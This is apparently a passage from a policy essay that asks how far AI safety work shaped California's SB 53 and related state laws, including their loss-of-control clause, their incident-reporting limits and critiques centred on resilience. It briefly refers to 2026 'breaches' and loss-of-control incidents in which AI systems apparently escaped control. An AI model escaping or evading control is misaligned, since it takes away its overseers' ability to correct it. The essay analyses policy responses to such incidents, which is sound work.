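Some law on AI transparency was likely even without AI safety work, but its coverage would have depended on its wording. For example, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold, but a developer that had trained nothing larger would have no duties under SB 53. If California had borrowed Commerce Secretary Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks", its law might not have mentioned loss of control, and Newsom would have had no existing definition to widen after the breaches.

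The reply is right, but it means that the law's opponents share the credit, or the blame. The committee's account of the late amendments shows that legislators responded to opposition by making some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Less than a year later, that limit was a main reason OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the California report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the bill a "watered-down successor" to SB 1047. AI safety advocates seem to have supplied the list of dangers, while their opponents decided much of what companies had to do about them.

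### Was it a good definition to inherit?

If AI safety work made this definition last, it is also partly responsible for what the definition leaves out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today". They were announcing a new nonprofit to work on resilience, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But two of them have ties to the state laws, since Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and Narayanan reviewed it.

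Their argument depends on a prediction that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, restraining a few leading developers only delays the danger. For example, California's law may lead an American company to publish a careful account of its hacking tests, but that won't protect a hospital running old software once criminals can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good and never refuses. The hospital needs repaired software, working backups and staff who know what to do when the computers fail.

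In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI systems that escape control. They looked for a position between those of cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who had mostly treated the summer's breaches as a crisis of alignment. By contrast, in Senator Scott Wiener's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, the three legislators behind the state laws asked the leading companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up.

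The criticism fits the state laws well, because they put duties on developers and none on the hospitals, banks and laboratories that would have to cope with an attack. It fits federal policy less well, because the longest part of Trump's 2026 order on AI security is about defending computer systems, and his 2025 Action Plan proposed screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

The two approaches also depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. If the gap of about eight months that CAISI found between DeepSeek and the leading American models is typical, tests of new American models give defenders several months' notice of what freely available models will soon do. That notice is of little use unless someone uses it to make repairs. If the gap closes, pre-release testing in the United States will lose much of its value as a warning, and resilience will matter more.

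### What one reversal can show

The policy reversal happened once, in a country that had an AI safety movement, so there is no case without one to compare it with. Looking at several framings and several governments helps a little, because an explanation has to account for what disappeared as well as what lasted. But the California, New York and Illinois laws are not independent cases, because New York and Illinois worked from California's text. Their agreement with it shows that the definition spread, but is little evidence of whether other legislators would have reached it on their own.

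Some of what happened in Washington may have had wider causes than Trump's election, because Britain dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name under a Labour government that had revoked no AI safety policy.

State drafters very likely took the compute threshold from earlier texts. The loss-of-control clause in the state laws probably came from AI safety work, since the other explanations account for it poorly. Federal testing for weapons and hacking would probably have come in some form without that work, though perhaps later and under different agencies. Whether California would still have passed any frontier law in 2025 is close to guesswork.

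Public documents record what legislators adopted but seldom who suggested it, and organizations overstate their own role in press releases. Drafts and emails from the weeks in summer 2025 when Wiener's office turned a whistleblower bill into a law on frontier models would be better evidence. If they showed that a company or the governor's staff had asked for the clause on loss of control, the best evidence for the advocates' influence would no longer hold.
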